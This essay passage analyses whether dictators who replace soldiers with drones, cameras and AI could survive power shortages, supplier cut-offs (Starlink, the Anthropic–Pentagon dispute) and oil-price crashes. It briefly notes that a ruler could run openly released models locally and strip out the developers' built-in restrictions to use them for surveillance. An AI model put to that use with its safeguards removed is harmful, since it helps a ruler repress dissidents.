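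A later case is easier to confirm. Late in 2000, soldiers from a missile base in the Ivanovo region, north-east of Moscow, occupied a power station after it cut power to their base, according to Energy Daily. Record-Courier's *Government assails power grid for cutting power to Russian missile unit*, which appears to report the same incident, names the platoon's commander and cites the power company. The military withdrew the soldiers and agreed to discuss its debts, and the company agreed to keep the electricity on.

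Between these incidents the armed forces paid only a small part of what they owed. The Jamestown Foundation reported that in one year the Defence Ministry used 10 trillion roubles' worth of energy but spent only 1.5 trillion roubles on it. The domestic electricity bill is one of the easiest for a government with armed men to put off. Threats also work better on power engineers than on drone mechanics, because anyone can see whether the power is back on. Foreign suppliers are out of reach, so Russian troops could not have occupied the offices of a company that cut its satellite links from abroad.

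But the ruler still needs somebody to make the threat. The sailors at Gadzhievo could act without electricity. Robots could seize a substation only while their batteries lasted and somebody could still direct them, so a ruler would be wise to keep some human guards near the switches. Coercion also can't keep a power station running without fuel and working equipment. A utility that gets 15% of what its largest customers owe will struggle to buy coal or replace old equipment.

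### Protected circuits, generators and solar panels

A ruler can also try to keep his machines running during power cuts, most simply by having the utility leave certain circuits on while it cuts off the rest. In the Cuban city of Bayamo, the electricity company protected one circuit because it fed the telecoms tower that serves the whole province, according to CiberCuba's *Granma Electric Company assures that they are working* (2026). In social media posts collected in CiberCuba's *In the chief's block of the UNE, there is power* (2026), Havana residents claim that officials' circuits stay on too. President Miguel Díaz-Canel has asked officials to review the list of priority circuits. It isn't clear whether police stations are on the list.

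Protected circuits work well when power is short but the grid is still running, and 57.5 MW would be easy to reserve. They don't help when the whole grid collapses. After a collapse in Cuba, engineers start small generators and build isolated networks, which supply hospitals, water pumps and communications first. A ruler could add his data centres to that list, but protecting the supply to a million cameras on separate lampposts would mean protecting much of the country's supply.

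Generators run only as long as they have fuel. Diario Las Américas' *Cuba* (2026) reports that after a national grid collapse in July 2026, diesel and fuel-oil engines that had helped restart the grid in the past stood idle for lack of fuel. A fuel blockade can therefore disable power stations and their backup together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or decision disables many machines. The ruler's best protection is a large store of diesel that he never shares, though he may find it hard to refuse hospitals that are running out.

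Solar power needs no fuel, and Cuba's solar parks produced 2,220 MWh on 12 November, according to Infobae's *La central Ernesto Guevara queda completamente fuera del sistema eléctrico* (2026). The 10,000 robots would use less than 3% of that and could charge at midday for a night patrol. The whole system would use 62%, and everything except the robots would need power through the night, when Cuba's shortages are worst. Supplying that power for 13 hours of darkness would take about 700 MWh of batteries, which would cost $140 million at an invented price of $200 per kilowatt-hour. The ruler would probably have to pay in hard currency, and pay again when the batteries wore out.

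A ruler could start by installing solar panels at the sites that matter most. ETECSA installed 54 panels in Jobabo to keep phones working for seven to eight hours (CiberCuba, *Power outages force ETECSA to install solar panels*, 2026). But scattered panels are easy to steal. In Santiago de Cuba, thieves took panels from base stations and equipment cabinets, which disabled three network sites on 13 June (CiberCuba, *We must take care of the golden goose that brings the dollars*, 2026).

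A ruler who protected only the capital would need far less backup power. A tenth of the system would draw under 6 MW, which a few large generators could supply for weeks from a modest store of fuel. During a blackout, he would have to use people to control the provinces or leave them alone.

### Attacks on the grid

A few faults can black out a large area. In March 2025 a short circuit on one line at a Havana substation started a grid collapse that cut power to 10 million people, according to Reuters' *Cuba reconnects electrical grid, restores power to much of Havana*. The collapse of September 2026 started with faults on two lines in Matanzas. In November the failure of a single line blacked out the whole province of Granma, according to Infobae's *Una avería en la línea de 110 kilovoltios deja sin electricidad* (2026). Richer states have the same weakness. In January 2026 five pylons fell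 in bad weather near Severomorsk, the headquarters of Russia's Northern Fleet, and the town had four days of blackouts, Reuters reported.

All of these were accidents or the result of neglect, but an opponent could cause similar damage on purpose, and a ruler can't guard every kilometre of power line. If the attack were timed for when a crowd was gathering, police officers would still be on duty, but a machine force might lose its network within hours. Restarting a collapsed grid in Cuba usually takes 48 hours or more.

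Sabotage also hurts the opposition. It cuts off water and phones for the people whose support the opposition needs, and it lets the ruler blame his enemies for every blackout, as Maduro did although no attack was proven. It would also achieve little against a capital with its own generators. The ruler is most vulnerable if his machines are spread across the country and he has dismissed the police who could have taken over, because he could then lose control of a provincial city in one night without a network.

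## Do suppliers gain the hold over rulers that soldiers lose?

A satellite link could keep a ruler's robots connected when a blackout takes down the phone network. He would then depend on the company that runs the satellites, which may be based in another country and could cut him off. Soldiers have leverage because a ruler can't do without them, and if he replaces them with machines, the machines' suppliers may gain that leverage. Three disputes from 2026, two involving SpaceX and one involving the AI company Anthropic, give some idea of how much leverage suppliers have.

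### The argument that power moves to firms

Severini makes the boldest claim, predicting that political influence will move to the firms that design, program and maintain military robots. He argues that a state's power rests on its citizens because they do its fighting, and that they can take that power back by dodging the draft, deserting or mutinying. He calls these "solved problems when robots predominate", but a state that fights with robots needs the firms behind them. He points out that small groups of wealthy warriors had similar influence in medieval Europe and Japan.

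Severini's main example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for planning and targeting software that Google helped start. Google left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over. The programme grew from a $70 million contract to one worth $1.5 billion, with nearly $800 million going to Palantir. Severini argues that once such software is part of everyday planning, officials struggle to change or even audit it without its developers, and taking back control costs more every year. But Maven also shows that a supplier can leave without stopping a programme if another firm wants the work.

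A government could nationalise a supplier it can't do without. Severini thinks this would fail, because these firms are valuable for how quickly they innovate, and their staff could leave for a competitor. This argument is persuasive for a great power in a technology race. But a dictator who only wants to control his own population can manage with older drones, and he can stop engineers from leaving the country. He could more realistically threaten to nationalise a firm, provided it is on his territory.

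Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, are more cautious. Governments want contractors who are highly competent and easy to control, but officials struggle to supervise people who know much more than they do, and strict supervision makes experts less effective. An uncontrolled contractor may do poor work, build things the government doesn't want, or sell what it builds to a rival.

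Johansen and Kruck describe four ways a government can handle the trade-off between competence and control. It can develop the technology itself, develop it jointly with firms, issue loose guidelines, or impose strict rules with penalties. They expect rapid technological change to push governments towards loose guidelines and rivalry between great powers to push them towards tighter control. When both pressures are strong, they expect strict rules. No option provides both full competence and full control, so governments keep changing their approach. The theory concerns advanced democracies, and a ruler with no capable firms at home doesn't face this trade-off.

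In their account, a government controls a supplier partly by threatening to withhold payment if the firm breaks the contract. A ruler who is already behind on his bills has lost that threat, so running out of money weakens his control over suppliers as well as soldiers.

### A price rise in the middle of a war

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, runs Starlink, a network of roughly 10,000 satellites that provides internet access. SpaceX sells the Pentagon a military version called Starshield. During the war against Iran, American forces used Starshield to guide LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that circles over an area before diving into its target.

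Reuters' *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike* (2026) reports that within weeks of the first strikes, SpaceX executives told officials that the military was paying about $5,000 per terminal for a service worth about $25,000. Officials objected that the higher price was a monthly fee meant for aircraft, whereas a LUCAS drone used the connection for minutes or hours. But the Pentagon was increasing its strikes and agreed to pay. Reuters says this almost doubled the cost of each drone from about $30,000, though an extra $20,000 would be an increase of about two thirds.

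Musk called the report "false" and a Pentagon spokesman called it "wrong", but neither said which part. Reuters cites Pentagon documents and two people familiar with the matter, and the Washington Post later reported that Musk had been angry about the cheaper subscription. So there probably was a dispute, but the evidence that the Pentagon paid the higher price is weaker.

SpaceX was in a strong position because no other company offers a comparable network. The Pentagon had some leverage too, since the US government provides about 20% of SpaceX's revenue. Officials went back to the company about the price during a ceasefire in April, when they were presumably under less pressure. A small country couldn't bargain like this because it would be a tiny part of SpaceX's business.

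We can learn little about arrears from this case because the Pentagon had plenty of money, but it shows that a supplier can raise its price when the customer can't wait. The increase would add more to the total cost of drones meant to last. A $30,000 patrol drone that stayed in service for a year would incur $60,000 in connection fees at the lower rate and $300,000 at the higher one, ten times its purchase price. A ruler could avoid most of these fees in his cities by using the ordinary mobile network, at least while it had power.

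In the invented budget of 100 for a machine force, a software subscription costs 5. If the supplier raised the price fivefold, as SpaceX reportedly did, the ruler would owe 25. In a normal year he could cover the extra 20 by buying fewer new machines. But if his funds then fell by 40, he would have 60 to pay 70 in wages, upkeep and subscription fees. At the old subscription price, those bills would have totaled 50, leaving 10 for new machines.

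### What happens when the supplier cuts the link

Russian troops in Ukraine were using Starlink terminals without SpaceX's permission. In early February 2026 (accounts of the date range from the 1st to the 5th), the company shut down every terminal that wasn't on a list of authorised users. Ma (2026), in *Iran used SpaceX's Starlink to command its forces and oversee drone attacks*, credits the cut-off with severely limiting Russian drones and allowing Ukrainian forces to inflict heavy losses and retake some territory. Other things may have contributed to those gains, and Ukraine had reason to talk up a measure it wanted SpaceX to keep.

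Russian troops had the terminals, but the company could still switch them off from another continent, leaving them useless. Russia had at least one substitute. Severini notes that both armies fly some drones on fibre-optic cables, which limit range and mobility but don't need a satellite.

Very few people have to agree before a supplier cuts off service. Mint's *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*, a Reuters investigation, describes Musk telling a senior engineer to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and Ukrainian troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav, though they later retook the town. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, Musk and a few engineers disrupted a military operation in a day, which would otherwise have taken a mutiny by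 a whole brigade.

Ukraine lost part of its Starlink service again on 14 October 2026, when terminals moving faster than about 160 km/h began losing their connection. That made some attack drones, and the interceptor drones that hunt Russian ones, almost useless. Hindustan Times' *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine* carries a Wall Street Journal report that Musk ordered the limit. Musk said the US military and the president decided such limits. President Trump denied involvement, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon had issued no such order. Censor.NET's *Trump called Musk and asked him to lift Starlink restrictions for Ukraine* cites a Reuters report that the White House had issued one.

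Officials said the service improved after Trump phoned Musk a week later. But President Volodymyr Zelensky said speeds had not returned to normal, according to IBTimes UK's *Ukraine's Starlink Speeds Improve After Trump–Musk Call, Officials Tell Wall Street Journal*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said a private contract between SpaceX and its customer governed the matter.

None of them blamed unpaid bills. Trump and Musk were both angry about Ukrainian attacks on Russian refineries, though nobody has proved that this caused the slowdown. A ruler who pays on time can therefore still lose a service over something else he has done. He may also struggle to find out who cut him off and what they want, whereas mutineers tend to state their demands.

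### Why SpaceX didn't cut off Iran

Iran seems to have used Starlink without being a customer. Ma summarises a Washington Post article of 28 November 2026, according to which a classified Pentagon report said that Iran had used the network to command its forces and oversee drone attacks. American bombing had damaged its usual communications. In Reuters' *Iran used SpaceX’s Starlink in attacks on US forces, Washington Post reports*, the Pentagon said it was not aware of such a report, so the claim depends on the Post's unnamed sources.

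SpaceX responded within hours when an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March, requiring identity checks for aircraft flying faster than 100 miles per hour. It later tightened its sales rules and paused a programme that let resellers pass terminals on to others. But it didn't shut down every terminal in Iran, because ordinary Iranians were using them to get around censorship. Gulf News' *Elon Musk in spotlight* describes this dilemma and adds that, according to the Post's sources, publicly sold terminals are difficult to keep away from adversaries.

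A list of authorised users was practical in Ukraine, presumably because a friendly government could help decide who belonged on it. In Iran, dissidents would have had to identify themselves, which could endanger them if the list leaked. Dissidents therefore unintentionally protected the government's own connection, even while the authorities were confiscating dissidents' terminals and jamming the signal.

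A ruler can hide a few command posts among thousands of civilian users, but probably not a large fleet of police drones, because SpaceX can see where a terminal is and how fast it is moving. Iran's use wasn't secret for long either. SpaceX concluded in early March, days after the war began, that Iran's military was exploiting the network.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, was an early supplier to the US military. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that by February 2026 its models were in wide use for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation.

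Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how the Pentagon could use the company's models. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei thought current AI was too unreliable to control. The Pentagon insisted on using the models for "all lawful purposes".

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists three sanctions that Trump and Hegseth imposed on Anthropic on 27 February and 3 March. They declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government has usually reserved for foreign adversaries. They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

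Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the government had used two different laws. In August the California court ruled that one designation was invalid and unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. It called the government's record of reasons "slim". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own work and from work that contractors do for it, but doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government.

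The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from performing some military tasks. By then, the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the installed version. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates.

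Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar pro-government rulings before.

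Meanwhile the Pentagon was replacing the supplier. On 10 September Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, said it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models and expected to finish that month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that relying on a single model had been a mistake. He claimed that military users preferred some of the replacements, but he was in charge of the switch and unlikely to say otherwise.

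The dispute doesn't seem to have stopped any military operation. Severini writes that American forces continued to use Claude during the strikes on Iran. Anthropic had refused to change its terms, but the government ended the relationship, and it could do so gradually. Switching took more than six months even though the government had ample money and several capable competitors to choose from. A bankrupt ruler would not have the money or time to switch suppliers during an uprising.

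The sanctions didn't make Anthropic give in either. The company says they have cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. But on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports. Unlike a dismissed soldier, who loses his income, a company with many other customers can afford a long dispute with one government.

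### How a supplier's refusal differs from a mutiny

The SpaceX dispute was over money, like the mutiny in Ivory Coast, and the Pentagon could end it by paying. Anthropic's conditions were closer to a soldier's refusal to carry out certain orders, except that the company set them out beforehand in contract talks, while a soldier may not know that he will refuse until he is facing a crowd.

A soldier may also refuse because he has relatives in the crowd or has to live among the people he is told to shoot. A foreign company's engineers usually have no such ties. Google's employees did object to military work in 2018, so conscience can influence a firm from inside. But Anthropic's condition on surveillance protected Americans and would have done nothing for another country's dissidents. Suppliers might give a ruler reason to pay on time and stay on good terms with Washington or Beijing, but not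 much reason to treat his own people better.

A mutiny becomes more dangerous as it spreads, as happened in Ivory Coast. But when a supplier refuses, its competitors have a reason to step in, as they did after Google left Maven and the Pentagon dropped Anthropic. Severini himself says that business leaders don't yet coordinate on such matters. A supplier without competitors doesn't need to coordinate with anyone, which is why SpaceX's position looks much stronger than Anthropic's.

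Suppliers can't easily take power themselves, but they can help a rival, as an army can when it chooses between two claimants. If a ruler and a rebellious general both used drones on the same network, the company that ran it could disconnect one side's drones and leave the other's flying, much as SpaceX did in Ukraine.

This changes the earlier argument that machines don't bargain. A rival can't make an offer to a drone, but he can make one to the company that keeps it flying. In the budget that resulted from replacing *m* members of the coalition with *k* machines, the ruler also has to satisfy *s* indispensable suppliers, each of whom can demand *y* on top of the normal price:

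*(W − m) z + k c + s y*

In a hypothetical case, a ruler who dismisses 200 generals but comes to depend on two firms saves money only if the firms demand, on average, less than 100 times what each general received, leaving aside the cost of the machines. A firm with competitors can't charge much extra, but one that can disable the whole force might demand a great deal, especially if a rival to the ruler is also bidding for its support.

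Whether a ruler can coerce a supplier depends mostly on where the supplier is based. He can arrest the owner of a domestic firm and, if he still has soldiers, send them into its server room. Even a democratic government gets some latitude in wartime. When the Washington court refused in April to suspend the sanctions on Anthropic, it weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A ruler can do little to a foreign company beyond seizing its local property or withholding payment, which he is already doing if he is in arrears.

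### How a ruler could become less dependent

The Pentagon's remedy was to have several suppliers. This limits what any one of them can charge, but the limit depends on how far ahead the ruler is planning. Suppose, again with invented figures, that changing supplier costs 12 in the budget of 100 and the new firm charges the normal price. A ruler who expects to need the service for six years should switch if his current supplier raises its annual price by more than 2. A ruler worried only about surviving the next six months would accept an increase of up to 24. A supplier who understands this can charge the most during a crisis, so the ruler has to bring in the second supplier in good years and keep paying it.

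Having several suppliers also protects a ruler less if one person or government controls them all. When the Pentagon replaced Claude, one of the new models was Grok, from Musk's company xAI, so it reduced its dependence on Anthropic partly by relying more on the man who controls Starlink. For a foreign ruler, three American suppliers would be little better than one if the US government banned them all from dealing with him, and he could do nothing to prevent such a ban.

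Stockpiling spare parts helps a ruler who loses a supplier, as it did with Iran's F-14s, but stockpiled satellite terminals are useless once the company blocks them. A model that runs on the ruler's own computers, however, keeps working after its maker stops supporting it, which may be why the government dropped its claim about the installed version of Claude. The supplier can still withhold updates, though the ruler might not notice they were missing until something around the model changed.

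Openly released AI models reduce a ruler's dependence on developers further, because anyone can download a copy and the developer can't take it back. A ruler doesn't need the best model to match faces against a list of suspects. He could also keep copies in several places and remove the developer's built-in restrictions, if he had people able to do it. This could largely free him from companies like Anthropic, but he would still depend on the makers of chips, batteries and satellites, and on the specialists he hired to adapt the model, who would have leverage over him.

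Home production lets the ruler pay in local money and threaten the supplier's owner in person, but Johansen and Kruck's trade-off suggests that the ruler would get worse machines. Lower quality might matter little for cameras and patrol drones, which have to work against crowds rather than a foreign air force. A satellite network is much harder to copy. In October 2026, more than four years into a war in which Ukrainian forces relied on Starlink, Ukraine's European partners were looking for an alternative, even though they had far more money and engineers than most dictators.

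### A patron who lets the bill wait

A ruler may not need to pay if a foreign government wants him to survive. That government might value a naval base, access to minerals or a friendly regime on its border more than the money, and tell its companies to keep sending parts on credit.

Suppose foreign parts and software cost 25 a year, and supplying them raises the ruler's chance of surviving a crisis year from 60% to 90% (these figures are invented). A patron that expected no repayment would still gain by supplying them if the ruler's survival were worth more than about 83 to it (25 divided by 0.3). A private company supplying them on credit would need about 11% interest just to cover the 10% chance that the ruler falls, if a new government would refuse to honour the debt. It would need much more if it doubted that the ruler would pay even if he survived.

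Machines may also suit a patron better than soldiers do. Soldiers need cash, which officials can steal before payday. A patron can instead send drone batteries, which are harder for officials to turn into personal wealth, and it doesn't have to send its own troops. Patron support is probably the best reply to the idea that the need for parts and software would bring back the fiscal-crisis check, because a patron can provide them when the ruler can't pay.

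But friendly governments don't always tolerate late payment on every bill. China let Pakistan postpone repaying the loan for Islamabad's cameras, but that leniency didn't extend to a late payment to Huawei in Lahore. The difference may be that a state bank held the Islamabad debt, while in Lahore Huawei was owed the money and decided for itself whether to send engineers. A ruler who relies on a patron needs it to give orders to the firm that does the repairs as well as to the bank.

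Patrons can run out of money too, as Iran's allied militias in Iraq reportedly found in 2026. Patrons can also be busy elsewhere. Russia and Iran kept Bashar al-Assad in power in Syria for years, but neither did much to stop the rebels' final advance in late 2024, when Russia was fighting in Ukraine and Iran's allies had suffered heavy losses against Israel.

The patron could also decide that a different ruler would cost less to support. If the current ruler relied on a human army, the patron would have to persuade officers to change sides, and some might stay loyal or warn the ruler. If the patron supplied both the drones and the software that controls them, it might be able to hand the whole force to a successor without consulting anyone in the country.

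## Would a ruler living on oil or other rents survive a price crash with automated enforcement?

A ruler with enough oil has less need of a patron, because he can earn the dollars for drone parts himself. He is also the hardest ruler for a fiscal crisis to check, since he doesn't depend on taxpayers and, with machines, would no longer depend on many of his enforcers. A general strike can ruin a government that relies on taxes, but an oil ruler can outlast one unless the oil workers also strike, as they did in Iran in 1978. He can still lose revenue if the price of oil falls or his buyers leave.

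A fall in the oil price cuts rents by a larger percentage than it cuts sales revenue. *Is America Suffering from the “Resource Curse”?* (Krugman, 2026) defines oil rents as the value of the oil minus the cost of producing it. Suppose a barrel costs $20 to produce and its price falls from $100 to $50. The price falls by 50%, but the rent falls from $80 to $30, or by 62.5%. If the barrel costs $40 to produce, the rent falls from $60 to $10, or by 83%.

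The ruler may also have little else to tax. Econbrowser's *Is a Natural Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?* estimates that a country where fuels and minerals make up half of exports grew 0.9% a year more slowly between 1970 and 2024 than one without resources. One suggested reason is that volatile commodity prices discourage investment. Other exports may not help much. Krugman counts Iran as a petrostate despite its manufactured exports, because most of them use its oil and gas.

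### Do busts bring down oil rulers?

Benjamin Smith's 2004 article on oil wealth and regime survival, the usual starting point, covers 107 developing countries from 1960 to 1999. It finds that oil wealth was associated with more durable regimes, fewer protests and fewer civil wars. In the states that depended most on oil exports, the price bust brought more protests but had no significant effect on whether the regime survived. Hlavac, in *Comment on Benjamin Smith (2004)*, questions how Smith dealt with reverse causality, since conflict can damage an economy as well as result from economic damage. He also questions Smith's use of the Polity index, which scores how democratic a country is.

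In later work, Brausmann and Grieg (2023) tried to get closer to cause and effect by studying discoveries of giant oil and gas fields, whose timing depends partly on luck. They note that Omar Bongo of Gabon, Qabus bin Said of Oman and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya each stayed in power for almost half a century and had large discoveries during their rule, while Pol Pot of Cambodia had none and lasted a few years. In the wider data, too, discoveries lowered an autocrat's risk of losing power. In their model, this is because a ruler with more resources is harder to overthrow, so plotters wait longer. But discoveries increase a ruler's oil wealth, so we may not learn much from them about what happens when the oil loses half its value.

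Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013), in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, compared each dictatorship with itself at different levels of oil income. Oil made dictatorships less likely to lose power to rival autocrats, but it didn't make democratisation less likely. The published version adds that dictatorships spend more on their armed forces as oil income rises, which may deter coups. If so, oil money and automated enforcement partly protect a ruler against the same danger. A ruler who already pays his generals enough to prevent a coup would gain less safety from automation than a poor ruler would, at least while the oil money lasts.

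The most relevant study is Krishnarajan (2018), in *Economic Crisis and Regime Breakdown*, which covers autocracies from 1875 to 2014. It measures a crisis by comparing a country's income per head with its average over the previous five years. Unstable governments can cause economic crises, so Krishnarajan also isolates the part of each country's slump that came from the world economy. Rulers without natural resources faced a much higher risk of irregular removal, such as a coup or revolution, during a crisis. Natural resources protected resource-rich rulers by giving them a constant income, more capacity to repress and better access to foreign credit.

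In a commodity crash, however, the income falls, and lenders who valued the oil may get nervous. Krishnarajan's result is therefore strongest as evidence about slumps that don't reduce the rents. It is still relevant to price crashes, since worldwide slumps often lower commodity prices too. He also finds that crises of all kinds have endangered autocrats much less since the 1960s, a period that includes the crashes of 1986 and 2014.

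Burke (2011), in *Economic growth and political survival*, found that faster growth made leaders more likely to keep their jobs, in autocracies as well as democracies, and reduced both regular and irregular departures. The study covered 160 countries from 1963 to 2001 and used export prices, trading partners' incomes and the weather to isolate changes in growth that domestic politics hadn't caused. A price crash that slows growth should therefore put a ruler at more risk, but Smith found no such effect on oil regimes.

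Burke and Smith may disagree partly because Burke tracked leaders while Smith tracked regimes, and a regime can replace its leader and survive. Burke's countries also include coffee and copper exporters that had no large savings. There is no agreed figure for how much a bust raises a ruler's risk of losing power, and there probably couldn't be one given such different outcomes.

The danger to a ruler also depends on the type of crisis. Krishnarajan finds that long slumps and high inflation are the most destabilising, while sudden shocks and currency crises do less harm. Pavlova's dissertation on financial crises in autocracies likewise finds that the danger varies by type, and that some policy responses keep rulers in power longer. A ruler who can cushion the first two or three years of low prices may therefore survive a short crash, but cushioning a long slump is expensive.

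### What happened after 1986 and 2014

The price of oil fell from roughly $30 a barrel in late 1985 to little more than $10 in 1986. It fell again from about $115 in June 2014 to under $30 in January 2016. The table compares six cases. Its reserve figures are rounded and show foreign assets held by the central bank.

| Crash | Country | Reserves at the start | Main cuts | What became of the ruler |
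|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Algeria | Small | Imports, subsidies | Generals forced him out in 1992 |
| 1986 | Saudi Arabia | Large | Building projects | Reigned until his death in 2005 |
| 2014 | Algeria | $190 billion | Investment, imports, state hiring | Resigned in 2019 under pressure from protesters and the army |
| 2014 | Saudi Arabia | $730 billion | Building projects, allowances | Survived |
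| 2014 | Angola | $30 billion | Investment, fuel subsidies | Retired in 2017; his party stayed in power |
| 2014 | Venezuela | $22 billion | Imports of food and medicine | Survived until American forces seized him in 2026 |

Savings seem to explain much of the difference between how Saudi Arabia and Algeria fared after the 1986 oil price crash. Saudi Arabia ran deficits for years and covered them partly with money it had saved in the 1970s. Algeria had no such savings, and in October 1988 young people rioted over prices and shortages. The army killed between 150 and 500 of them. President Chadli Bendjedid then legalised opposition parties. When Islamists won the first round of an election in December 1991, the generals made him resign and cancelled the second round.

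After 2014, savings explain much less about which rulers survived. Algeria's reserves had fallen by roughly $24 billion a year to about $80 billion by the end of 2018, enough to last about three more years at that rate, when President Abdelaziz Bouteflika fell. The protests against him began over his plan to run for a fifth term. Venezuela had the least money and by far the worst economic collapse, yet Nicolás Maduro stayed in power for more than a decade after prices fell.

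The newsletter *Why Economic Crises Do Not Always Topple Autocrats* argues that a leader's survival depends less on total suffering than on whether the people who could remove him suffer. This fits Venezuela well, where Maduro cut imports that ordinary people needed and gave military officers control of food distribution, mines and the state oil company. The newsletter also cites research on 117 developing countries, which found that autocracies that hold elections adopt new welfare programmes at about twice the rate of those that don't. A ruler who holds elections already has a system for directing help to the people whose support he needs. Maduro's party used one to hand out subsidised food boxes.

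Rulers mostly protected their enforcers. Saudi Arabia cut state employees' allowances in 2016, then restored them in April 2017 and gave soldiers at the front in Yemen two months' extra pay. In Venezuela, inflation destroyed the value of ordinary soldiers' wages, and hundreds of soldiers and police crossed into Colombia in 2019, but most senior officers stayed loyal. Unpaid enforcers didn't remove the ruler in any of the six cases. The army forced the president out in both Algerian cases, but it was well funded at the time and acted for political reasons.

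### The same crashes with machines

If Chadli had already replaced most of his riot troops with machines in 1988, the machines could hardly have fired more readily than the soldiers did. But they might have changed what came next, because Chadli would not have depended on his generals. Without their veto, he could have let the election go ahead or refused to hold one, so it's impossible to say whether Algeria would have ended up with more freedom or less.

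Bouteflika's fall is the clearest case where automation might have saved a ruler. Crowds marched every week, the police mostly held back, and he fell after the army chief asked for him to be declared unfit. If the presidency had controlled an automated force, the army chief's opinion would have mattered much less. But Bouteflika had had a stroke in 2013 and rarely appeared in public. His relatives and aides would have been giving the orders, so they would probably have fought over who controlled the president's access to the system.

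Automation would have changed little in Saudi Arabia, where the enforcers were loyal and the treasury could have paid for either human or automated enforcers. In Angola, José Eduardo dos Santos chose to retire, and his successor, João Lourenço, soon removed dos Santos's daughter as head of the state oil company. An automated force that answered to the president would have passed to Lourenço on the day he took office, leaving dos Santos with no old comrades in command posts to protect his family.

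Automated enforcement might have made Maduro's position in Venezuela worse. He could reward officers with mines and food contracts when he was short of dollars, but a drone manufacturer would have wanted hard currency, which American sanctions on the state oil company would have made hard to get from January 2019. Venezuela sold gold abroad, which would have paid for some parts. But the government couldn't keep half its Su-30 fighters flying or prevent blackouts, and it probably wouldn't have maintained robots any better.

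Different kinds of unrest also require different kinds of enforcement. *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020) notes a growing consensus that oil-rich autocrats often struggle with violent challenges but easily suppress other forms of pressure. Patrol drones and cameras would mostly help against nonviolent pressure, which these rulers already handle well. They would need military machines to fight armed rebels, and those cost more and wear out faster.

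### Will the savings outlast the slump?

Let *S* be the ruler's savings, *B* the least he can spend in a year and stay in power, and *L* his yearly income during the slump. He can last for

*T = S / (B − L)*

years. Suppose he has savings of 200, needs 100 a year and earns 60 (all figures here are invented). He lasts five years. If his income recovers before then, the crash was merely unpleasant.

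Automation changes *B*, and savings on enforcers' wages may matter less than savings on keeping the population quiet. Suppose that, of the 100, the ruler spends 20 on enforcers and 50 on subsidies, welfare and government jobs that keep people quiet. Even if machines cost as much as the enforcers they replace, they might make him confident enough to halve the 50. He would then save 25, which is more than the whole cost of his enforcers. He would need 75 a year, and his savings would last more than 13 years.

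A related theory from Mesquita et al., which extends the winning-coalition model to include revolutions, makes this plausible. A threatened leader can buy people off with more public goods, or he can take away the ones that help them organise, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. They find that leaders with natural resources or foreign aid are best placed to survive revolutionary threats and to avoid them. Taking these freedoms away can hurt the economy, but a ruler who lives on oil needs less from the rest of the economy. Machines would make taking them away cheaper still, provided that angry people didn't overwhelm the machines.

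How long the savings need to last is hard to predict. Oil prices stayed low for about 14 years after 1986, apart from a spike when Iraq invaded Kuwait. After 2014 they took more than seven years to get back above $100. National recessions vary even more in length. Krishnarajan lists autocrats who outlasted them, including Bongo in Gabon (1977–1988), Paul Biya in Cameroon (1987–1994) and the Al-Sabah family in Kuwait (1980–1982). Not all of the listed recessions were oil price slumps. The list also has the United Arab Emirates in recession from 2005 to 2010, when oil was mostly expensive. That recession probably appears because the arrival of millions of foreign workers pushed down income per head.

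A fleet of durable drones might outlast most of these slumps. At the 5% failure rate from the earlier invented example, with mechanics swapping parts, about 68 out of 100 drones would still fly after seven and a half years without new parts, and 49 after fourteen. A ruler who needed only half his fleet could almost have got through the years after 1986 without buying anything.

Batteries would fail much sooner, but the ruler could still replace them in an ordinary crash. If he had 10,000 drones and replaced 40% of their batteries each year at $200 each, he would spend $800,000 a year, or $2.4 million if battery prices tripled. Any oil exporter could afford that, even with oil at half its usual price.

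Losing access to buyers, as Iran did under the blockade of 2026, is more dangerous to a ruler than a price crash, and a price recovery wouldn't help him. The governments that stop his tankers may also freeze his reserves. So a ruler with automated enforcement has much more reason to fear sanctions or a foreign navy than a fall in oil prices.

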